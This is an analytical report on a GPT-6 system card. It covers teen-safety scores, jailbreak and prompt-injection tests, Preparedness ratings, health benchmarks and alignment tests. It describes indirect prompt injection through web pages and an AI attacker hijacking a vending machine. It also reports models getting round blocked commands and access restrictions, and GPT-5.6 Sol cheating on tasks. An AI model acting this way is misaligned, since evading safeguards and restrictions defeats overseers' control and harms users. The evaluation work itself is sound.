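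Sol failed 23.0% of the emotional-reliance cases in October, up from 7.9% in August. For nicknames to explain the whole increase, about two-thirds of Sol's October failures would have to be false alarms, and almost three-quarters of Luna's. These shares are minimums, because if some August failures were also false alarms, the true August rates were lower and even more of the October failures would have to be false alarms. OpenAI could check this by correcting the grader and scoring all four models again. If the gap nearly disappeared, the nickname explanation would be right.

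A change in the grader between August and October could also have lowered the scores. The August scores in the comparison match those OpenAI published in August to three decimal places. OpenAI's results normally vary a little from run to run, so it may have reused the old scores instead of retesting the August models. If so, a stricter grader could make the new models look worse even if they behave the same as the August models.

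Astra's earlier scores make the result harder to interpret. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six under-18 tests, including emotional reliance. If the same grader judged Astra, the problem with nicknames didn't stop a GPT-6 model from improving. OpenAI may have made the October models friendlier when it adapted them for chat, leading to more nicknames, more real encouragement of attachment, or both. Only an increase in nicknames would support OpenAI's explanation.

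If the teen classifier blocks unsafe replies in ChatGPT, teenagers see fewer of them than the under-18 scores suggest, including Luna's score for sexual content. The rate at which disallowed replies reach teenagers may therefore be lower than 9.6%, even in difficult conversations. The classifier doesn't explain why Luna's score fell, because OpenAI also tested the August models without system-level safeguards.

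If the classifier caught nine out of ten of Luna's unsafe sexual replies, the October failure rate on the hard cases would fall from 9.6% to about 1%. The same classifier would have cut the August rate from 1.6% to 0.16%, so teenagers would still see six times as many unsafe replies as before. To cancel out the regression, the October safeguards would have to catch five out of every six unsafe replies that the August safeguards let through.

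A classifier is also likely to work better on explicit sexual text, which is fairly easy to recognise in a single message, than on emotional reliance, which can build up over weeks through replies that look harmless one at a time. "I'm always here for you" could be a friendly remark, or one of many such messages that together make a teenager feel she needs nobody else. The classifier is therefore a better remedy for Luna's sexual-content score than for the larger falls in emotional-reliance scores.

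OpenAI's remaining reply is that the new models refuse harmless requests less often. That is a real benefit to weigh against the regressions, though it doesn't explain any of them. It particularly matters for teenagers, who may ask ChatGPT questions about sex, their bodies or their moods that they don't want to ask an adult. A model that avoided those subjects altogether would score well on the content tests but leave teenagers to find worse answers elsewhere.

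OpenAI may have reduced refusals of harmless requests by making the models better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or by making them more permissive. Better judgment would also reduce unsafe answers. OpenAI claimed this for Astra, which it described as a "Pareto improvement", meaning better on one measure without being worse on the other. A more permissive model would refuse fewer harmless requests but give more unsafe answers, and Luna's results on sexual content would fit that pattern. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by reporting refusals of harmless requests separately for each category. The trade-off is smaller for emotional reliance, because a model can answer a teenager's questions without acting like a romantic partner.

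Human review and the nickname problem could each explain part of a decline, but neither applies to Luna's drop on sexual content for teenagers. The classifier only reduces the effects of that drop. It is smaller than the drops in emotional reliance, but OpenAI explains it the least in its replies.

### How ChatGPT identifies teenagers

OpenAI applies its protections for teenagers only to users whom it knows or predicts to be under 18. When it introduced age prediction in January 2026, it said the system considers a user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, and how they use ChatGPT over time. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can verify their age to get the adult settings back.

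OpenAI trains the model to behave differently when the user is under 18, for example by refusing romantic roleplay and encouraging the user to contact parents or teachers. Outside the model, ChatGPT limits the sensitive content teenagers can see, suggests breaks during long sessions and gives parents some controls. The content tests measure only the model's behavior.

The under-18 scores also apply only to teenagers whom ChatGPT correctly identifies as under 18. OpenAI tested Astra on the under-18 cases with its teen protections in place, which makes sense for a test of teen rules. But a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult gets the adult rules, so the adult scores are the relevant ones for that user. If ChatGPT correctly identified 80% of teenagers, the other 20% would get neither the stricter model behaviour nor the teen classifier, however well both work. The under-18 scores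 can't reveal this problem, because the test treats every case as a conversation with a teenager.

The system can also make the opposite mistake and treat adults as teenagers. Those adults lose access to some material but are not put in danger, so OpenAI has a good reason to err in this direction. If it errs too far, many adults will have to prove their age to use a product they pay for. In practice, the shares of teenagers the system misses and adults it wrongly restricts matter as much to teen safety as a few points on a content test, so outside testers have reason to examine the whole system. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried more than 4,000 prompts and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s.

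OpenAI continued to work on these problems after the October release, updating Luna on 29 October and announcing new protections for teenagers a day later in a post listed on its *Safety* page. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on the same adult, under-18 and image tests as the October card. But Terra is for Work and Codex, so even an excellent score on emotional reliance there wouldn't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem in ordinary conversations. To show that, OpenAI would have to test the updated Luna and the October and August versions on the same conversations, using a grader that can distinguish a nickname from a romantic relationship.

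## Tests of resistance to deliberate misuse

In OpenAI's tests of deliberate misuse, an attacker tries to make the model do something it shouldn't. The October models did better on these tests than on the content tests. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that both resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. They also almost never let users override higher-ranking instructions. They were less reliable against instructions hidden in outside material such as web pages, which matters more to people who use ChatGPT to search.

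### How the jailbreak test works

OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test uses automated attackers that converse with the model and adjust their strategy based on its answers. OpenAI derived these attackers from its red-teaming, in which it attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. A grader judges whether the model's replies would meaningfully help someone do harm. The model can pass by refusing or by giving a harmless answer.

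Each attacker can make a limited number of attempts, called its budget. With a budget of 50, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the 50 attempts. OpenAI calls this score the worst-case defender success rate. It is stricter than the share of attempts that the model blocks.

If the attempts are independent and the model blocks each one with probability *p*, it blocks all *n* attempts with probability *p*ⁿ. The table applies this formula to two imaginary models.

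| Attacker's budget | Model that blocks 98% of attempts | Model that blocks 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% |

If attempts were independent, a one-point difference at the first attempt would grow to 24 points by the hundredth. But models resist misuse better on some subjects than on others. A model that always resisted nine requests out of ten and always failed on the tenth would score 90% however many attempts were allowed. A steep curve therefore suggests that persistence works, while a flat one suggests that the model is weak only on certain requests.

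Grader errors also affect the results more at high budgets. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless reply in 200 as dangerous, a model that never gave harmful help would still fail about 39% of the time with a budget of 100. In August, OpenAI said that it expected more variable results at high budgets because both the model and the grader have to work reliably. It was still changing the test then and called its results "directional rather than definitive".

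The most relevant number of attempts to test depends on the attacker. A curious user will probably give up after a few tries, while a determined one might make hundreds, at the risk of losing the account. Tests that allow only a few attempts provide little evidence about determined attackers, and anyone who finds a working jailbreak can share it.

### The October jailbreak results

OpenAI reported that both October models resisted these attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget it tested. This is perhaps more impressive for Luna, because the free model did better than the model paying users had before. It is also a change from August, when OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did about as well as their recent predecessors.

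The results behind the phrase "at every budget" are closely related, so they are not several separate confirmations. An attack that succeeds within 10 attempts also counts against the model at 50 and 100. If OpenAI calculated the whole curve from one set of attacks, a lucky run for one model would raise its score at most budgets. OpenAI also states which model did better but not by how much, and a lead of two points would mean much less to users than a lead of thirty.

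Press reports of the card also put the October models slightly below the September models, with broadly overlapping confidence intervals. If adapting the models for conversation had seriously weakened their resistance to jailbreaks, this comparison should show it.

A confidence interval is a range around a score that allows for chance. If OpenAI repeated the test many times with fresh attacks and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true rate.

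Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose that a September model resisted 86% of 400 attack scenarios and an October model resisted 80% of another 400. Their intervals would overlap slightly, at about 83% to 89% and 76% to 84%. But the interval for the difference between them would be about 1 to 11 points, which excludes zero, so the decline would be statistically significant.

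Broad overlap makes a real difference harder to establish but doesn't rule one out. If the scores were 82% and 80%, the interval for the difference would run from a 7-point decline to a 3-point improvement. To show that the October models were no more than 3 points worse, OpenAI would need about 1,400 scenarios for each model, even if the two scores were equal. Both models scored lower than in September, but this is weak evidence that the adaptation had an effect, because it would happen about one time in four even if the adaptation had none.

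The adaptation therefore probably reduced the models' resistance to jailbreaks very little, though a modest loss is possible. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have come with the September models, which OpenAI trained with methods similar to Astra's.

The improvement is more likely to extend to new attacks if the test attackers differed from those OpenAI used in training, because a model can learn to recognise one attacker's habits without becoming much harder for others to fool. For Astra's multi-turn test, OpenAI used attackers it had kept out of training, which were "quite different" from the ones it trained against. Astra still did better than earlier models, which is good evidence that its resistance extends beyond the attackers it trained against. If OpenAI tested the October models with the same attackers, their results are similarly good evidence. Even so, people outside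 the company may think of methods that none of its attackers use.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives OpenAI's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page all as text. The model's basic design does not force it to treat some of that text as commands and the rest as information. OpenAI trains its models to follow an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy, in which system and developer instructions rank above the user's. The model should use text from a web page or file to inform its answer, but should not follow instructions in it.

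OpenAI tests two kinds of attack on this order. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, someone else hides instructions in outside material. The October scores in the table come from 鲍, and those for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's September card. A dash means the September card gives no figure.

| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted | Indirect attacks that worked |
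|---|---|---|---|
| October GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% | 1 in 35 |
| October GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% | 1 in 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% | 1 in 476 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 96.23% | 1 in 27 |

The October models' resistance to prompt injection has been called close to perfect. That is fair for direct attacks, but these mostly threaten the company that set the rules, such as a shop whose customer-service bot gives away discounts. An indirect attack can hurt the user, who has usually done nothing wrong and may never see the hidden instructions.

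On indirect attacks, October Sol had only about a quarter fewer failures than GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed about 14 times as often as Astra, and Luna failed 20 times as often. Most of Astra's improvement on this test therefore seems not to have reached the models that ChatGPT uses for ordinary conversations. The gap could be smaller than it looks, because the scores come from different cards and OpenAI may have strengthened the attacks between September and October.

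Luna also scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, but this isn't necessarily a regression. The August Luna is the fairer comparison, but OpenAI tested it with an older set of attacks, which covered connected services, web search and calls to other software. OpenAI dropped those tests in September because recent models scored too close to full marks for the results to be useful.

The newer tests use GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red and the models defending against it improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In one trial it took control of an AI-powered vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders.

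OpenAI uses the GPT-Red method for both training and testing, so a score of 99.99% may partly reflect the models' training against this kind of attacker. For one of Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Doing the same in the prompt-injection tests would make their scores more convincing.

Indirect attacks are especially relevant to ChatGPT because it searches the web, where anyone can publish a page, and often chooses which pages to read without asking the user. A page about ferries, for example, could contain hidden instructions to recommend a particular boat company and leave out complaints about it, and the user might get a biased answer. If ChatGPT also has access to the user's email or files, a successful attack could expose private information. Injected instructions can also affect the buttons and forms in an interactive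 answer, which need their own safeguards.

A failure rate of 1 in 35 overstates how often ordinary searches go wrong, because most web pages contain no attack and GPT-Red's attacks are unusually strong. But an attacker can plant instructions on many pages and needs only some of them to work. The Decoder made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, against which about 3.8% of the stronger attacks succeeded. If attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 44% against October Sol, 58% against Luna and 4% against Astra. This difference between the models matters for tasks that combine web pages with private data.

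### What the High rating means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning how much a model could speed up AI research. A model that reaches High capability, the level below Critical, in one of these areas needs safeguards against severe harm.

OpenAI reported that Sol and Luna both rated High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement. The August GPT-5.6 models had the same ratings.

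In biology, a model rated High could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A model rated Critical could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help. The ratings describe what a model can do, whether or not it would agree to do it, so OpenAI measured the August models' capabilities at maximum reasoning effort.

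OpenAI used four tests of laboratory skills to decide whether its August models reached the High level in biology. One consists of 350 virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, each about a detailed laboratory scenario. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Both August models exceeded OpenAI's warning threshold on three of the four tests, but neither exceeded a warning threshold on the tests for the Critical level.

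These results don't prove that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Answering questions about experiments is easier than doing the experiments, and a novice might not know what to ask. But OpenAI warned that its tests show the minimum a model can do, since better tools or further training might bring out more ability. Treating the models as High is a sensible precaution given both uncertainties.

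The two October models, Sol and Luna, have the same rating but very different cybersecurity capabilities. Sol's reported scores on two capability tests were 82.62% on ExploitBench and 68.85% on SEC-Bench Pro, while Luna's were 44.66% and 48.50%. A higher score means the model could be more useful to both defenders and attackers. Astra, which is rated Critical, is more capable than either.

The October models reportedly have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers: refusals trained into the model, checks while the model is answering, warning signs from the user's account, monitoring, and enforcement against people who break the rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the aim is to put barriers along the whole path to severe harm. A person who gets one dangerous answer may still need many others, and each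 further request gives OpenAI another chance to notice the misuse.

Keeping the same safeguards is consistent with keeping the same High rating. But that rating has no finer grades, and the October models are probably more capable than the ones they replaced. If so, each failure could be more useful to an attacker, and the safeguards outside the model must work at least as well as before to keep the risk at the same level. Better refusals by the model itself would help offset the added risk.

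### New training against misuse

According to 鲍, OpenAI updated its safety training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence, drawing on lessons from real use. It also trained the models to consider the conversation's history when a single message doesn't reveal the risk. For example, a question about when a neighbour usually gets home is alarming if the user wrote earlier about wanting to hurt him.

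Sol and Luna both improved on biology prompts. On prompts about severe threats, Sol scored 0.980 for safe refusals, up from 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use prompts, which concern knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, its score rose from 0.945 to 0.971. The failure rate roughly halved in both categories.

The improvement on dual-use prompts is harder to judge because many people who ask such questions are students and scientists, and no figure is given for how often the models refuse harmless biology questions.

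Cybersecurity showed no similar improvement. OpenAI's opening summary says that the models refused more high-risk requests in both areas, but the details further down describe their cybersecurity safety scores as comparable to those of GPT-5.6. OpenAI took these scores from real ChatGPT conversations and from artificial tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The new training may still have helped against jailbreaks, which were tested separately.

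OpenAI also wrote that both models inherited safety improvements from Astra, but did not list them all. Astra's main improvement against misuse was new training that made it more robust to jailbreaks, including in long conversations. The October models' results suggest that they inherited much of this robustness. They also match or come close to Astra on direct prompt injection, but not on indirect attacks.

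OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from those users while answering the same requests from others. If the October models do this too, a tester with an ordinary account would see only the more permissive behaviour.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the system

Astra's adjustable refusals combine a decision made outside the model with behaviour that OpenAI trained into it. Usually, outside controls and trained behaviour are easier to tell apart. When the model refuses, it writes the refusal itself, and a user may change its answer by continuing the conversation. A system-level safeguard can block a request even if the model would have helped, and OpenAI can also suspend the user's account.

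OpenAI's arrangements for security professionals separate its system-level safeguards from the model's own refusals. The safeguards screen cybersecurity requests in normal use, but sometimes block legitimate defensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue, a form of access that removes those safeguards for defenders. Even with this access, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses some requests, such as attacking a live system to test its security. OpenAI trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often and offers it to trusted defenders through Daybreak Red.

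OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests on the model without ChatGPT's outer safeguards, as it had with the August models. If it did the same in October, the scores probably understate how hard it is to get dangerous help from ChatGPT, where an attacker also has to get past the classifiers and avoid losing the account. These layers add less protection if they share a weakness. For example, wording that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from a classifier.

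Tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show how much results can depend on the test. By OpenAI's own measure, the model handled 95.4% of severe-threat prompts safely. An outside evaluation, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. According to SecureBio, the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining safeguards in the model with others around it.

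These results can both be right. SecureBio counted refusals, while OpenAI may also give credit for a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. The prompts also differed, and SecureBio tested a version from before the July release. But the gap of almost 30 points is much larger than October Sol's 2.6-point improvement on OpenAI's test. Repeating SecureBio's test on the October models, with and without ChatGPT's safeguards, would show how much protection comes from the new training and how much from the system around it.

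## Tests of factual accuracy and health answers

A false ChatGPT answer about a rash or a tax deadline can do harm even when nobody is trying to misuse the model. According to press reports of the October card, the October models made fewer factual errors than the August GPT-5.6 models on nearly all of OpenAI's measures. The detailed health figures below come from the September versions of Sol and Luna, so they are only indirect evidence about the October versions. The September versions gave much shorter health answers than GPT-5.6, with mixed results, and did about as well with simulated users in distress.

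### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations in which ChatGPT users reported a mistake in an earlier model's answer, then tests new models on them. In August, a language model with web access checked each new answer for false statements.

As OpenAI described it in September, the test measures whether the new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. If a user complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong year for a treaty, a new answer with the right year but a wrong signatory would fail on the first measure and pass on the second.

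OpenAI had already reported improvements on such conversations before October. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate statements on them. In August, OpenAI said errors had fallen further, by roughly 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% for Luna. The September models made "substantially fewer factual errors" than their GPT-5.6 counterparts and improved most at very low reasoning settings. If the October models kept that pattern, the many people who use ChatGPT at Instant would benefit.

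"Nearly all" covers at least four comparisons if OpenAI used both measures for both models, and more if it tried several reasoning settings. An exception would matter more for Luna at Instant, where more errors would affect a large share of free users, than for Sol at Extra High, where they would affect fairly few conversations.

Percentage reductions also don't show how often the models are wrong. A 60% reduction could mean the error rate fell from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%.

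Flagged conversations can't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI selected them for containing errors. Suppose a model gives a million answers, 3% contain a mistake, and users flag 1% of the answers with mistakes. All 300 flagged conversations would contain a mistake, even though the model's error rate was 3%.

The selection can even make an unchanged model look better. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. If it gets each of those 300 questions wrong 40% of the time, it will answer about 180 of them correctly on a second attempt. Running both models afresh is therefore fairer than comparing new answers with the flagged ones. Even then, the selection may favour the newer model, as in the hard content tests.

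Users also flag only the mistakes they notice. Many people would spot the wrong release date for a favourite film, but few would spot a wrong statement about how two medicines interact. The test probably contains too few hard-to-spot mistakes like this, which are more dangerous partly because people don't recognise them.

In August, OpenAI partly filled this gap with two other sets of questions, one from ChatGPT conversations that depended heavily on facts and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Luna's error rate fell by only about 30% on the first set but by over 60% on the second, so an improvement on one kind of question doesn't reliably carry over to another. The hallucination part of OpenAI's October card has a section only for user-flagged cases.

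### Wrong claims and wrong answers

An error rate can mean the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. OpenAI measured both in August. The two rates can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 | 10 |
| Claims in those answers | 100 | 200 |
| False claims | 8 | 6 |
| Answers with a false claim | 2 | 6 |
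| **Share of claims that are false** | **8%** | **3%** |
| **Share of answers with an error** | **20%** | **60%** |

A smaller share of the newer model's claims are wrong, but it makes more claims, and more of its answers contain a mistake. The error rate per claim matters most to someone who wants a single fact from a long answer, while the share of answers with a mistake matters more to someone who plans to act on the whole answer. Both measures count all mistakes equally, whether a misspelt name or a wrong dose.

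Shorter answers can make a model look more accurate even if its individual claims are no more reliable. If each claim independently has a probability *p* of being false, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing an error, while an answer with 11 claims has a 20% chance.

Shorter answers could explain part of GPT-6's improvement. On HealthBench, OpenAI's main health test, the September Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, the same reduction as from 20 claims to 11. If its answers to flagged questions shrank as much, fewer would contain an error even if each claim were as likely to be false as before. Users would still benefit if the model had left out only padding. But OpenAI's two measures for flagged conversations both apply to whole answers, so they can't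 separate greater accuracy from brevity. OpenAI could largely settle the question by also publishing the share of claims that are false and the average length of the answers.

### HealthBench

HealthBench consists of realistic conversations about health, each with a list of criteria written by physicians. The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness, communication, and whether the model recognises when someone needs care, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. If a parent writes that a baby has a fever, for example, an answer might gain points for asking the baby's age and lose points for suggesting aspirin. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is the percentage of available points the answer earns.

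HealthBench has three variants. HealthBench Hard uses especially difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that several physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' work.

Long answers have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, with 2,000 characters as the baseline. On the main test, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above the baseline and adds 2.99 for every 500 below. The September Sol's answers averaged 977 characters, so the adjustment raised its score by 6.1 points, from 47.1 to 53.2.

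The table gives adjusted scores. GPT-5.6 appears twice because OpenAI published one set of results for it in August, when it tested the versions for ChatGPT, and a different set in September.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Sol, September | September GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, September | September GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 55.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
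| Hard | 31.4 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| Professional | 54.0 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 44.1 | 55.7 | 60.8 |

The fairest comparison is among the September results. Both GPT-6 models did worse than GPT-5.6 on the main test and on Hard, and slightly better on Consensus. On Professional, Luna, the lighter model, gained 5.1 points and matched Sol.

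OpenAI linked the lower scores to the shorter answers, which covered fewer of the details that the criteria reward. Sol's score on the main test fell by 8.5 points before adjustment for length and by 3.8 points after it. The adjustment may not be accurate, because these answers were shorter than those OpenAI used to work it out. Shorter answers are often easier to use, but in health a missing detail could be the symptom that should send someone to hospital. The Consensus scores offer some reassurance because they suggest that the models kept the points on which physicians most agree.

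OpenAI considers Professional the most informative of the four tests. It thinks scores on the main test are close to the level where differences between leading models are mostly noise. Luna's 1.3-point drop may therefore be noise, though Sol's drop is harder to dismiss.

GPT-6 Luna's September score on Professional is 16.7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's August score, but 11.6 of those points are the difference between GPT-5.6 Luna's own two results. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which probably explains much of that difference, although the model versions may differ too. If OpenAI tested the October models at Instant, they could therefore score well below the September models even if they are no worse at the same setting.

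Astra's scores also show how the setup of a test can change its result. OpenAI published Astra's HealthBench scores on 3 September and revised them on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test. In the corrected scores, Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2 points on HealthBench Professional and by 1.3 on the main test. A lead of 1.3 points could easily depend on such a mistake. HealthBench is public, so outsiders can look for similar errors by running it on the models that OpenAI sells to developers, but they can't do this with the flagged conversations, which OpenAI keeps private.

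### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI released a separate public test for mental health two weeks before the October update. It developed the test with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but this one also covers more common conversations, such as those about everyday stress, a difficult relationship, or how to support someone else.

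This makes it harder for an overly cautious model to do well. A model that suggested a crisis line whenever a user mentioned sadness would be little help to someone who wanted advice about an argument with her sister.

According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief, MentalHealthBench has 1,215 artificial conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 criteria with different weights. The simulated users include teenagers, adults and people caring for someone else. Artificial conversations protect real users' privacy and let OpenAI publish the whole test, but they may be tidier than real ones, in which people leave things out, change the subject or return to an earlier subject a week later.

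The August card contains no MentalHealthBench scores because the test did not exist yet. To compare the October models with GPT-5.6, OpenAI has to run the older models on the new test. The test is public, so developers can train on its conversations, deliberately or not, and its results will probably become less informative over time.

### Simulated users who keep pressing

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an October 2025 update, which the company prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to distressed users by 65–80%.

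Its "dynamic" tests use a second language model to play the user. Suppose the simulated user writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the television. If ChatGPT replies sympathetically but vaguely, he might answer that he is glad somebody finally believes him. Unlike in the content tests, the user's later messages depend on ChatGPT's replies, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last.

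The tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The cases are deliberately difficult, and the score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. These were the August results, alongside those of ChatGPT's previous model.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | August Sol | August Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
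| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

On self-harm, the share of bad replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9% when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June update, an increase OpenAI found statistically significant. In September, OpenAI found no significant differences between the new Sol and Luna and their GPT-5.6 counterparts on any of the three tests. Matching GPT-5.6 on self-harm is not very reassuring, given that earlier increase. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests.

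The scores measure individual replies, so they don't show how many conversations go wrong. Suppose each conversation has ten replies and 9.9% of all replies are bad. If the bad replies occur independently, about 65% of conversations contain at least one. If they all occur in conversations where every reply is bad, only about 10% do. The two cases need different remedies, because a model that gives an occasional bad reply may recover in its next message, while one that goes along with a delusion throughout a conversation could do far more damage. OpenAI could distinguish them by reporting the share of conversations with any bad reply and the longest run of bad replies.

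Another weakness is that the simulated user may not behave like a person in crisis. The research organisation Transluce tried to address this in an independent evaluation published in August. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and used anonymised information about real chats from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its 157 simulated users more realistic. It found that recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69–82% for three older models. The newer models still sometimes helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. The results show that a model can respond well to an obvious crisis and miss one that looks like a writing task, but they don't cover GPT-6 because Transluce tested models released up to July.

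### Early answers and accuracy

ChatGPT can now start writing before a search finishes, so its first lines may be less accurate even if its finished answers are as good as before.

The order of a health answer matters because a patient who stops reading before a warning could be harmed. Suppose someone asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. ChatGPT might begin by saying that a short course is fine for most people, then add after a search that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys when taken with some of those tablets. A HealthBench criterion that rewards the warning would normally give the same points wherever the warning appeared. The grader for flagged conversations might also find no error, because the opening is true of most people.

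The simulated users have the same limitation if they receive each reply in full before they respond. Real people can interrupt a reply or act on what they have read so far.

The accuracy and health sections of the October card cover flagged conversations, HealthBench, MentalHealthBench and simulated users, but none is devoted to early answers. Those tests would measure some of the effect of early answering if OpenAI ran them with it switched on, but a combined score couldn't separate that effect from the other differences between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. To isolate it, OpenAI would have to run the October model on the same questions at the same reasoning setting, with early answering on and off, and grade both the opening and the complete answer.

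## Simulated tasks that test obedience and honesty

OpenAI's alignment tests measure whether a model that meets an obstacle, such as a locked folder or a broken search tool, accepts the limit and is honest with the user about it. The October models did better than the GPT-5.6 models on the tests with published comparisons, but in one of those tests Sol still got round a restriction in 28% of cases. It is uncertain how well these results predict real behaviour, because the models increasingly recognise that they are being tested.

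### Respecting Auto-Review

In Codex, a model runs most of its commands in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes do little harm. In a procedure OpenAI calls Auto-Review, a second model checks some of the commands that have to run outside the sandbox. If it judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the first model not to try anything substantially similar.

Each test case starts in the middle of simulated office work, just after one of the model's actions has been refused. Suppose the model tried to free up space by deleting a shared folder, and Auto-Review blocked the command. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the job, such as listing the largest files for the user to review. It fails if it tries to delete the same files one by one, or exploits a mistake in the Auto-Review settings to avoid the check.

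Even the GPT-5.6 models usually passed. In the results OpenAI published with the September models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 7.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%, almost always by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Sol never tried, and GPT-6 Luna sometimes tried but never succeeded. The October card covers this test again for the chat versions, and 杨 reported in general terms that these versions evade safeguards less than their predecessors.

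### Respecting Warnings

The restriction in this test comes from the simulated workplace, for example an "access denied" error or a notice about a content policy. Each case starts after the model has run into the restriction. If a user asks for a budget and the salary folder is locked, the model should report that it doesn't have access. If it takes the salaries from an old email attachment instead, it fails, because the lock was meant to keep it from seeing them.

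The failure rate is the share of cases in which the model saw the restriction and still completed the task another way, against the restriction's intent. 杨 reported these rates from the October card:

| Model | GPT-5.6 version | October GPT-6 version | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 34% | 28% | −6 points | −18% |
| Luna | 27% | 15.9% | −11.1 points | −41% |

The October Sol therefore got around more than one restriction in four, and Luna about one in six. Sol's fall from 34% to 28% could be due to chance if OpenAI used few cases. If the cases are independent, it would take about 450 per model for Sol's fall to be statistically significant, but only about 100 for Luna's. The September models showed the same pattern, a modest improvement for Sol and a much larger one for Luna, which makes it more likely that both improvements are real.

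GPT-5.6 Sol was also an easy model to beat. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. GPT-6 Astra is a tougher comparison. In late September, it persisted after a warning in 17.4% of runs at maximum effort. October Sol seems to show only part of Astra's restraint, though the two models' rates come from different system cards.

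GPT-5.6 Sol's own results show how rough such comparisons are. When OpenAI first published the test on 3 September, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 64% of the time, almost twice the 34% in the October comparison. OpenAI revised the test later in September and may have used a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol in October. The definition of failure may also have changed. In September, OpenAI described the failures as attempts to find a workaround, while 杨's description of the October figures covers only successful workarounds. An unsuccessful attempt would therefore count as a failure only under the September definition.

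### Is Luna more restrained or less able?

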